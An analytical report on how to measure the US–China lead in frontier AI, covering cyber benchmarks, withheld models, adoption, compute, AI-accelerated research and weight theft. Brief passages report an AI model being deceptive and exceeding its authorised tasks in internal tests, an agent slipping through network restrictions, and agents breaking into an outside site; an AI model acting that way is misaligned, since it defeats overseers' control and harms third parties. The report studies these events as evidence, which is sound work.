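UK AISI summarises its results as a lag of four to seven months for leading open-weight models, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 fits the newer range, but DeepSeek's model lagged further on "The Last Ones". UK AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

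The lag in cyber is short, but the gap in scores is very large. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21% and Claude Mythos Preview at 57%. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and GPT-5.5 scored 70%. In April 2026, the American models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that UK AISI has recorded. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the American models from just before those jumps.

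UK AISI cautions that its figure of four to seven months doesn't predict whether followers will repeat the April jumps as quickly. If they do, an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 between August and November 2026. Kimi K3, released in July, was still far short, scoring 32% on ExploitBench in a joint test by UK AISI and the American CAISI. The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 76%. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint test, about three points more than in CAISI's own test earlier that month, so small differences on ExploitBench aren't reliable.

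The two institutes could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how they had to host it. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks, so the estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models. That makes it a poor basis for estimating a lag in months, but the detailed results still show a clear gap. The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

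On "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a small, poorly defended network, Kimi K3 usually stalled about halfway through but completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, at least against a network like this. Kimi K3 could therefore plausibly be the rival's model in a scenario that involves breaking into such a network, but on these results it could not fill that role if the scenario needs a new working attack on Chrome.

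## How do unreleased models and uneven adoption change the measured lead?

Most test scores are for models that outsiders can use. A developer may have a better model that it hasn't released, and a country may have good models that few of its firms use. A lead calculated from the scores of released models leaves out both of these deployment gaps.

### Three dates for one model

More than one date could count as the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks, Anthropic staff could use a first early version from 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour check that it wouldn't damage the company's internal systems. On 7 April, Anthropic gave selected partners access for defensive security work. It decided against a general release because the skills that help defenders find flaws would also help attackers.

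On 9 June, the public got Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has the same trained parameters as Claude Mythos 5, a model newer than Mythos Preview that only trusted partners can use. Fable 5 adds filters that detect requests in risky fields such as cybersecurity and send them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The public therefore still had access to only about Opus 4.8's level of hacking ability.

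The lag depends on which starting date is used. The table shows the delay from each of the three dates to 7 March 2027, when scaling01 expects Chinese models to reach Mythos Preview's level.

| What happened | Date | Delay until 7 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff began using an early version | 24 February 2026 | 12.4 months |
| Selected partners got access | 7 April 2026 | 11.0 months |
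| The public got a model of the same class | 9 June 2026 | 8.9 months |

The delay varies by three and a half months, although every row uses the same score and forecast. scaling01 counted from 7 April because the early version may have differed from the model Anthropic later tested, and because nobody outside the companies knows when staff first used most other models. The second reason is stronger, since an analyst who dates Mythos Preview by internal use and Chinese models by public release adds six weeks to the American lead just by dating them differently.

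Mythos Preview doesn't affect Kimi K3's backward-looking lag, because Kimi K3 scores well below it. An unreleased model widens the capability gap and lengthens the forward-looking lag as soon as it exists, but it changes the backward-looking lag only when a follower gets close to its level.

The date from which a scenario should measure the lead depends on why Mythos Preview matters in it. If the model matters because it speeds up Anthropic's own research, the lead should be measured from February. If it matters because defenders can repair their software before attackers have an equally good model, the date is April, and if it matters because businesses can buy it, the date is June.

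### Astra, and what OpenAI kept back

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, and paying users were to follow within days (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a test of the model's behaviour before internal use, but doesn't say when that use began. It is therefore unknown how long OpenAI held Astra before releasing it, though the company says it delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

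Customers didn't get all of Astra's abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. It also reports a perfect score on the hacking test ExploitBench, but Astra achieved this with special access, not in the version most customers use. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the tasks in training, so it built a new set from 20 recent flaws. Astra still did far better on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

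The difference between Astra's 100% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3's 32% gives a rough idea of what the two developers have built but is a poor guide to what their users can do. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around Astra's safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and change it, so an attacker without special access to Astra might get more help from the weaker model.

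On 28 September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had gone beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. It was also better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

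OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the public on 17 November. For at least the seven weeks in between, it had a model that was in some ways more capable than the one outsiders could test, but it is unclear how much this model added to OpenAI's lead. Digital Trends also reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped its most capable systems from using tools after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions. During such a halt, a company can have a strong model but get little work out of it.

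Scenario writers can't assume a standard delay between limited and wider release. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google gave the model to selected cybersecurity partners on 30 September. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses and consumers 13 days later. At Anthropic, 63 days passed between Mythos Preview's release to partners and the release of Fable 5.

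### Followers hold models back too

It is tempting to add the leader's holding time to the measured lag, on the theory that the best American models are always hidden. That is right only if followers release their own models at once. If "holding time" means the time between a developer having a working model and releasing it, then:

Lag between working models = lag between releases + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

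Suppose a follower releases a matching model eight months after the leader. If the leader held its model for three and a half months before release and the follower held its own for one, the follower was really ten and a half months behind. If the holding times were reversed, it was five and a half months behind.

scaling01 believes that American companies hold their models longer, and estimates that their more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the lead. The same post suggests that Kimi K3 looked so close to the frontier in July because OpenAI and Anthropic were keeping back new models that had presumably finished training. OpenAI's later account supports this only in part. The company paused some of Astra's training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July, so Astra was not yet finished.

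Chinese developers now withhold abilities as well. Luz Ding and Mark Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship without downloadable parameters and that Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release. Moonshot filtered cyber material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The released model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. No independent tester has confirmed these figures. If they are roughly right, measuring the cyber lag from the released model overstates how far behind Moonshot is in what it knows how to build.

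This problem could grow, because China's commerce ministry has drafted rules that could restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. Foreign testers might then see the best Chinese models late or never. For now, the only firm figure here for how long a laboratory held back a model is Anthropic's six weeks, and there is no matching figure for a Chinese laboratory. A writer could reasonably add a month to the American lead to allow for unreleased models, but adding three and a half months would assume that Chinese laboratories hold back nothing.

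### Does wider use outweigh a better model?

Anthropic sees the United States and China competing on four fronts: intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience. It ranks intelligence first, partly because better models attract more users at home and abroad, and mostly leaves resilience aside. But it concedes that China could overcome a deficit in intelligence by deploying slightly weaker models faster in its economy and security services, and by winning customers abroad with cheap, subsidised AI. Beijing already has a programme for spreading AI through the economy, the AI+ Initiative.

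A small advantage in adoption speed can outweigh a typical lead in models, but only if adoption is slow. Suppose the leader gets a new capability today and needs ten years to put it to full use. A follower that gets the same capability eight months later but needs only nine years would finish four months ahead of the leader. If the leader needed only six months and the follower were again a tenth faster, the follower would make up just 18 days of its eight-month lag.

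Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks adoption is slow. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, throughout their economies than from being first to invent it. He applies this argument to AI in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter, ChinAI. He writes that more than ten earlier technologies took a long time to spread, and that electricity took decades to change armed forces, where it mainly affected communications, transport and logistics rather than weapons.

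Anthropic expects much faster adoption, claiming that a government could field a new AI capability, such as coordinating swarms of drones, within weeks. Ding objects that Anthropic's source is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, and that people have exaggerated how much drones there use AI. He also argues that the case for chip controls weakens if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, because China would have time to build its own chip industry.

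Ding also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than America. Chinese businesses are half as likely as American ones to use cloud computing, and he adds that China's armed forces and industry share technology, facilities and staff less efficiently than America's do. Both points are a serious problem for Anthropic's unfavourable scenario, in which faster adoption gives China the advantage. But cloud use is only a stand-in for AI adoption, and a government that prioritises AI could do better with it than it did with the cloud.

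The main reply to Ding is that AI may not spread like electricity. One reader complained that Ding's newsletter barely considers AI improving itself and quickly becoming far more capable. Ding grants that this could make AI different. But he points to an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time, they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to redefine their jobs. He expects such changes to take much longer across a whole economy or army.

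The experiment also supports Ding's critics, because the three engineers did adapt. A laboratory that uses AI to speed up its own research has to reorganise only itself. The Firefox developers benefited from Mythos Preview within weeks, without waiting for other firms to adopt it. Ding's history is strong evidence against a scenario in which an eight-month lead in models brings economic or military dominance by 2028, but much weaker evidence against one in which the developer benefits from its lead inside a single laboratory or through a single cyberattack.

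Adoption can also be hard to assign to a single country. Ding notes that Perplexity, an American AI search company, offers its subscribers the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Each use of Kimi through Perplexity counts towards domestic adoption for the United States and global distribution for China.

### More copies of the same model

Two countries could have equally good models and equal shares of firms using them, and one could still get far more work out of AI. Running a trained model is called inference, and it takes computing power just as training does. The number of copies an actor can run at once is roughly:

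Copies = chips available for inference / chips needed per copy

If each copy of a model needs eight chips, an actor with 800,000 chips for inference can run 100,000 copies, while one with 80,000 can run 10,000. Both would get the same benchmark scores, but the first would have an AI workforce ten times as large. Newer chips can also make each copy faster, so counting copies alone may understate the advantage.

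Efficiency can reduce the difference. If the smaller actor got its model to run on four chips per copy, it could run 20,000 copies and the ratio would fall to 5 to 1. Gains of this size can come quickly. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. The two releases were eleven weeks apart. If cost is a fair guide to the computing power used, OpenAI could do over three times as much of that work with the same chips.

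The value of extra copies depends on the task. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts on "The Last Ones". If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten copies succeeds. The true figure is probably lower, because copies of one model may share the same weaknesses. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, and running ten copies doesn't help if the model can't do the task at all.

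Work that is easy to divide, such as searching thousands of programs for flaws, benefits most from more copies of a model. A research project gains less if each experiment must wait for the previous one's result. A follower short of chips must also choose between running its current model and training the next one, so a tie in capability may not last.

### What a scenario should record

A scenario can cover all this with four entries next to the lead in months. The evidence for them in 2026 is uneven.

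| Entry | Evidence in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Date of first internal use | Anthropic gives 24 February for an early version of Mythos Preview | OpenAI's safety overview gives no date for GPT-6 Astra |
| Date of public access | Developers announce it | Some abilities may stay restricted, so the entry should list them |
| Copies running | Epoch AI estimates how much computing power developers use | A writer has to guess the share used for inference and the chips per copy |
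| Share of firms or users | Ding's comparison of cloud computing in China and the United States | Cloud computing is a different technology |

The estimates of computing power come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), which so far covers only American developers. Epoch warns that its figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain. The estimates can support a rough comparison between American laboratories, but comparing the number of copies running in the United States and China requires national chip counts instead.

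A writer who gives the share of firms using AI also needs to note how much those firms use it, because a firm where a few employees ask a chatbot questions counts the same as one that runs thousands of agents. Google's figures for its own use of Argon are closer to what the writer needs. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that Google says the model increased the code its AI agents submitted by more than 35% and cut the number of changes engineers had to undo by nearly a third.

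## How does a lead grow when AI speeds up AI research?

When AI does part of a developer's research, each better AI system helps the developer build the next one sooner. The leading developer's lead can then grow enormously when measured in one unit but stay the same in another. A mathematical model with two developers and one equation is enough to explain why.

### Two developers on the same path

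Let x be a developer's capability and f(x) the speed at which it improves once it has reached that level. If AI helps with research, f rises as x rises. Both developers follow the same law:

dx/dt = f(x)

The follower starts from the same level as the leader, but L months later. It passes through each level at the same speed as the leader did, so it reaches each one L months after the leader. The lag stays at L months, however steeply f rises.

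If a follower is L months behind, the capability gap is the progress the leader made in the last L months, so the gap widens as the leader speeds up. If the leader has improved at ten times the old pace for the past six months, a six-month lag equals five years of progress at the old pace. The table sets the old pace at the recent growth rate of 14 ECI points and a 15-fold increase in effective compute per year.

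| Pace of progress | Lag | Time to make the same progress at the old pace | Gap on the ECI | Ratio of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 6 months | 6 months | 7 points | 3.9 |
| 3 times the old pace | 6 months | 18 months | 21 points | 58 |
| 10 times the old pace | 6 months | 5 years | 70 points | about 760,000 |

The gap in points grows in proportion to the pace. The ratio grows much faster, because each further month of progress multiplies it again. A steady six-month lead and a lead of 760,000 to 1 are both correct descriptions of the bottom row.

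In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why fast progress may come in "growth spurts" that fade. First, some improvements have limited room to continue. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. Second, AI may speed up only part of the work. If two steps of training use the same amount of compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one of them, the total falls by only about half.

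The leader's capability gap widens during a spurt and narrows again when the follower goes through the same spurt L months later. A leader in such a scenario has only about L months to exploit the wider gap.

### A follower that progresses more slowly

Now suppose that at every level of capability the follower improves at a fraction c of the leader's speed at that level. If the leader took T months from the start to reach some level, the follower takes T/c months, and it also started L months later. Therefore:

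Lag at that level = L + (1/c − 1)T

With c = 0.5 and T = 12 months, the lag is L plus 12 months. If the follower started six months late, it will reach the leader's one-year level 18 months after the leader did. Those 18 months are the forward-looking lag at the end of the leader's first year. The backward-looking lag is then only nine months, because the follower has worked for six months and covered what the leader covered in its first three.

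| Follower's speed at each level (c) | Backward-looking lag after the leader's first year | Forward-looking lag on the same date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.8 | 7.2 months | 9 months |
| 0.5 | 9 months | 18 months |

In a fast takeoff, the follower's lag in months has little time to increase, so it stays flat or rises slowly even while the ratio of effective compute grows very rapidly. At c = 0.75, a three-year takeoff adds 12 months to the forward-looking lag, and a one-year takeoff adds only four.

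The fraction c compares the two developers at the same level of capability. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent moves at half the leader's pace in August 2027, but that figure compares them on the same date, so it doesn't give the value of c for the formula.

### The multipliers in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* uses a research speed multiplier to describe how a lead grows. The multiplier is how many times faster a developer's algorithms improve with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a developer makes as much progress in one week with AI as in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish.

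The multiplier leaves out growth in computing power, which accounts for about half of normal AI progress and which AI does not speed up in the story. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times faster. The last two columns apply the same adjustment to every stage.

| Date in the story | What AI can do | Multiplier | Overall pace | Old-pace progress in two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
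| Early 2026 | Write code under supervision | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 months |
| January 2027 | Nearly match the best engineers, but choose experiments less well | 3 | 2 | 4 months |
| March 2027 | Do all the coding | 4 | 2.5 | 5 months |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research, with some human direction | 10 | 5.5 | 11 months |
| August 2027 | Match the best human researchers at much higher speed | 25 | 13 | 26 months |
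| September 2027 | Outdo every human researcher | 50 | 25.5 | 51 months |

DeepCent's two-month lag in August equals between 11 and 26 months of progress at the old pace, because OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 to 25 over those two months. If the multiplier then stays at 50, a two-month lag soon equals more than four years of progress at the old pace.

The multiplier measures relative speed, so it doesn't guarantee endless progress. *AI 2027* gives the example of a model whose training cost has been halving every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but it would perhaps halve only five to ten times before researchers ran out of improvements.

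In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain where the scenario's multipliers come from. They assume that an AI able to do all the coding would speed up that part of the work about 100-fold. Research as a whole would speed up far less, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to decide which ones to run. They list the remaining benefits, such as catching bugs before an experiment wastes compute, and guess a range for each. They multiply these guesses to get 5.8, then lower the result to 5.

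They used three methods to estimate how much an AI that matches the best human researchers would speed up AI research. The first extended the list of separate benefits and gave a speedup of 417 times, which they rejected as too high. The second started with human researchers working 30 times faster. Each would have only a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought, which reduces the speedup to 7 times. They then raised the estimate to account for 30 times as many workers and a higher average level of talent, and lowered it to 26 times because so many of the workers would be copies of the same mind. The third method adjusted the results of a survey of five current or former employees of AI companies and gave 24 times.

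Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 25 and were surprised at how closely the last two results agreed. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods include the same estimate that a workforce of only top researchers would be 2.5 times as productive. That estimate comes from a survey of eight people they knew. Kokotajlo and Lifland based their figure of 5 for automated coding on the same kind of list that produced the rejected 417, and they acknowledge that the forecast depends heavily on intuition.

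Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast also allows a lead to be measured in years of human research. In the scenario, OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027, and its AI matches the best researchers in August. They estimate that human researchers with no extra compute would probably need about four years for that step, so a follower five months behind would be about four years of human research behind. For the next step, to an AI vastly better than the best researchers, their median is 19 years of human research, but their 80% range runs from about two years to 380, which makes a lead measured this way almost impossible to estimate at that stage.

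### Slower starts and measured returns

The same group has since replaced this model. AI Futures (2025) forecasts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model did, largely because it predicts smaller research speed-ups before that point. If the newer model is right, a month of lead will keep roughly its current value for several years longer than the earlier model implied. The lead's growth would accelerate later, but the rise could still be steep.

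A more basic disagreement is about how much progress a given amount of research produces. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's simplified model, each doubling of all the research labour ever done doubles the value of an AI researcher's work r times. If r is above 1 and AI does the research, progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips, because each improvement makes the AI researchers productive enough to find the next one sooner.

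Kokotajlo and Lifland work through one case in which r is about 4 and another in which it is about 2.3. Tom Davidson, who built an influential earlier model of takeoff, used 2 as his best guess. They say they chose higher values because they put more weight on jumps in the quality of AI's thinking.

Davidson and Daniel Eth later considered, in a report for the research group Forethought, whether automated research could cause a rapid acceleration through software alone. Studies like this one use past data to estimate the returns to research, whereas *AI 2027* assigns a multiplier to each milestone. Cunningham and colleagues cite the report among studies which find that algorithmic progress did not sustain its own acceleration in the past, because earlier discoveries didn't make later ones easy enough to find. An acceleration would need an additional loop in which better AI does more of the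 research.

The difference between the lag and the capability gap matters to scenario writers because a larger r makes f(x) steeper, which widens the gap at any given lag. The lag itself stays the same as long as both developers have the same r.

### Does compute for experiments limit the loop?

AIs that do research can think faster than people, but their experiments take just as long to run on the same chips. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in September 2027, each thinking at about 50 times human speed. They speed up algorithmic progress only 50-fold, because OpenBrain lacks the compute to test more of their ideas.

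Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and 10% on the final training of the models it released. If experiments and ideas have to grow together, adding AI researchers without adding chips will soon do little to speed up research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace compute in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

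The case against a hard limit is that researchers waste many experiments. AI could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and choose better ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight people, who thought that a company staffed only by its best researchers would progress about six times as fast as one staffed by its median researchers. They attributed roughly a threefold difference to choosing better experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe that AI could eventually choose experiments over a thousand times better than the best people, but there are no data on abilities so far beyond human ones.

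A stronger reason to expect a limit comes from the finding of Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with a deliberately extreme formula, in which C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute:

C = min(A, T) × T

Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until training compute grows. If A were larger than T for both developers, their capability would depend only on compute. A follower with an eleventh of the leader's training compute would then lag by the time the leader took to grow its compute 11-fold, which is 18 months if compute grows fivefold each year.

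Cunningham and colleagues also give a less restrictive explanation for the finding. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that work well on large runs and had little reason to look for others. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers might find plenty of improvements that don't need more of it.

A shortage of compute for experiments would slow the whole takeoff, so each month of lead would represent less progress. But it would also lower c for a follower with fewer chips, so the lead in months would grow.

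### From a compute advantage to an algorithmic one

Anthropic relies on the second effect when it argues that a lead in compute compounds into a lead in algorithms. In the two-developer model, this is the claim that c is well below 1 for China.

A guess in the *AI 2027* forecast gives a rough value for c. After informal polls of researchers, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a frontier researcher with a tenth of the compute would work at 40% of the speed. If the same relationship holds for other amounts of compute, a researcher with half the compute would work at 76% of the speed, and one with a fifth would work at 53%.

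DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute in August 2027. OpenBrain was at DeepCent's present level two months earlier, when it had less compute than it has now. At Dean's growth rate of 3.4 times a year, DeepCent has about 60% of what OpenBrain had then, which makes c about 0.8. Over the next two months, DeepCent's lag would grow from 2 months to about 2.4. That still rounds to two months, so the scenario's constant "two months" is compatible with a real compute handicap.

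Anthropic gives no derivation for its 12 to 24 months, but the same method can supply one. Suppose China has an eleventh of America's compute, both sides' compute grows 3.3-fold a year, and China starts eight months behind in spring 2026. China then has about a fifth of the compute America had at the same level of capability, so c is 0.53 and the lag at first grows by almost half a month every month. By early 2028 the lag would be about 15 months, which is within Anthropic's range. If the ratio between the two countries' compute stayed the same, the lag could never pass 24 months, because at that point China would have as much compute as America had at the same level of capability.

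This derivation fails for 2026. Estimates for that spring already put the ratio at 9 to 1 or more. If it was 11 to 1 throughout the year, a seven-month lag in January should have grown to about 11 months by late September, but Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for two models of that time.

Either researchers can do more with few chips than Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed, or something else kept the lag small. Anthropic blames smuggled chips and copying, but any other knowledge that passed from the leader to its followers would also have reduced the lag. The compounding Anthropic describes may well be real, but in 2026 it wasn't strong enough to outweigh whatever was helping the followers.

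### What the evidence from 2026 shows

Until recently, writers had to guess the multiplier because only the developers could observe it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence must come from inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published a first version of such a measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index.

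The index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March.

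This is a very fast change in how people work, but the 26% doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If the tasks that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The true figure could be higher, since AI also helps with most of the other tasks, or lower, since supervising AI takes time. The index also comes from Anthropic's own assessment of its internal records, such as Slack messages.

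When AI speeds up some steps of research, the slowest remaining step can cancel much of the gain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Research output is unlikely to have risen nearly as much.

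Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and more research produces better algorithms. If a 1% improvement in algorithms comes back round this loop as more than 1%, progress accelerates without any extra chips or people. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

Return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

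They set the first quantity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5, because they assume that better algorithms work like more compute, and models gain about 6.5 ECI points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold. The loop then sustains itself if the second quantity is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive.

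The actual gain appears to be smaller. Studies from early 2025 found no clear benefit from AI, but in spring 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as fast with Claude. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the best Claude model of early 2025, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop was not sustaining itself but was getting stronger and could soon become self-sustaining.

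That conclusion depends on the figure for algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of tenfold progress a year for the whole process of building a model. Using that figure instead of threefold lowers the required gain to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. But if engineers had become only twice as fast, the gain would be about 4% a point, below both thresholds. OpenAI's research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, since the company reported that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coders grew 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold.

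The evidence from 2026 therefore supports a multiplier that is above 1 and rising, but it doesn't settle how far the multiplier will rise. In August 2025, before most of this evidence existed, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate prediction, gave 8%. The middle row of the first table shows this tripling, which turns a six-month lag into a 58-fold ratio.

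### Who gets the speed-up?

If AI speeds up research by the same amount for every developer that reaches a given level of capability, the lag in months stays the same. On the day before Kimi K3's release, the best American model was 8.9 ECI points ahead of the best Chinese one. If each point makes researchers 9% more productive, American researchers with their best model would have been about twice as productive as Chinese researchers with theirs. But American researchers also worked without that advantage when their own best model was at the Chinese level. A writer who predicts a growing lag needs a reason why Chinese researchers would get less help from AI at that level than American researchers did.

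Access to tools could even shrink the lag. A follower that can use the leader's released model for its own research gets more help than its own models could give, and c may be above 1. The leader can prevent this by keeping its best model for internal use, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2. The date outsiders get a model therefore affects how fast they catch up, as well as what they can do with it.

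Running AI researchers also takes chips. The Business Times reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal research platform in August. A follower with fewer chips could run fewer agents, so its multiplier at that level would be lower even if it knew everything Anthropic knew.

Money can widen the lag in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which a better model brings in more revenue, which pays for the chips and data to build a still better model. This loop can favour one company over its domestic rivals even if AI does no research. It may be weaker than it sounds, because investors still fund much of AI companies' spending and can back a follower that they expect to catch up.

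The speed-up may also be uneven across kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate only in fields such as software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Broader abilities might improve at the old pace because they depend on data that are slow to collect. A leader that was six months ahead in everything could then be the equivalent of five years ahead in writing software but still only six months ahead in work such as negotiating a contract. The software lead may be the relevant one for a scenario that depends on AI designing better AI, but a scenario about the whole economy can't assume that the lead grows as much in other work.

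## What does theft do to a lead?

A follower that does all its own research reaches each level of capability some months after the leader. A follower that steals from the leader can skip some of that research. How much this shortens the lead, and how long the gain lasts, depend on whether it steals a finished model or the knowledge of how to build one.

### Stolen weights and stolen secrets

A model's weights are its trained parameters. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief who has them can run and adapt the model without further research. Stealing research secrets, such as a better training method, doesn't give the thief a model, but it can improve every model the thief later trains, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use them.

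Developers can train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that stole this technique before its inventors published it would not have gained a model to deploy, but it could have used the technique to make each of its later models more useful.

Stealing a model's weights cuts the follower's lag to the age of that model. If a follower is six months behind and steals a model that the leader finished a month ago, its lag falls to one month as soon as it gets the copy running.

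Secrets take longer to help, and even a complete set would help less at first. At the growth rates used earlier, a leader that is six months ahead has 3.9 times the follower's effective compute, with 2.2 times coming from more training compute and 1.7 times from better algorithms. A follower that stole every algorithm would close only the algorithmic gap. It would still have to train a new model, which would be about 3.6 months behind instead of six.

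A stolen secret stops helping the follower when a better method replaces it, or when the follower would have found the method anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think this can take anywhere from weeks to years. Spies who keep sending new secrets are more valuable, because they speed up the follower's research for as long as they stay in place.

### How the lag reopens

Once it has the stolen model running, the follower has to make further progress with its own chips. Let c again be the follower's speed as a fraction of the leader's speed at the same level of capability. If the lag is one month just after the theft, then t months later:

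Lag = 1 + (1 − c) × t

The table takes its values of c from the guess used earlier about how much a shortage of compute slows research.

| Follower's compute, compared with the leader's at the same level | c | Lag 6 months after the theft | Lag 12 months after the theft | Time until the lag is 6 months again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.76 | 2.4 months | 3.9 months | 21 months |
| A fifth | 0.53 | 3.8 months | 6.6 months | 11 months |
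| A tenth | 0.40 | 4.6 months | 8.2 months | 8 months |

Without the theft, the lag would have started at six months and grown at the same rate. On this simple calculation, the thief stays five months closer to the leader permanently.

In practice, the follower would probably lose part of the gain over time. If the leader's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, the leader had about 1.7 times as much compute when it reached the stolen model's level as when it passed the follower's old level. The follower has the same chips as before the theft, so its compute is now a smaller fraction of what the leader had at the same level, and c falls.

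### The same theft in other units

The next table measures the theft in several units, assuming that the leader has five times as many chips and that both sides had released their best models before the theft.

| Measure | Before the theft | Just after it |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking lag | 6 months | 1 month |
| Ratio of chips | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Ratio of effective compute behind the best models | 3.9 to 1 | 1.25 to 1 |
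| ECI gap between the best models | 7 points | 1.2 points |
| ECI gap between the best released models | 7 points | 7 points, if the thief keeps the copy secret |

Theft doesn't change the ratio of chips, because the thief gains no chips. It shrinks the ratio of effective compute by a factor of about three, but published estimates of the American compute lead differ by more than that.

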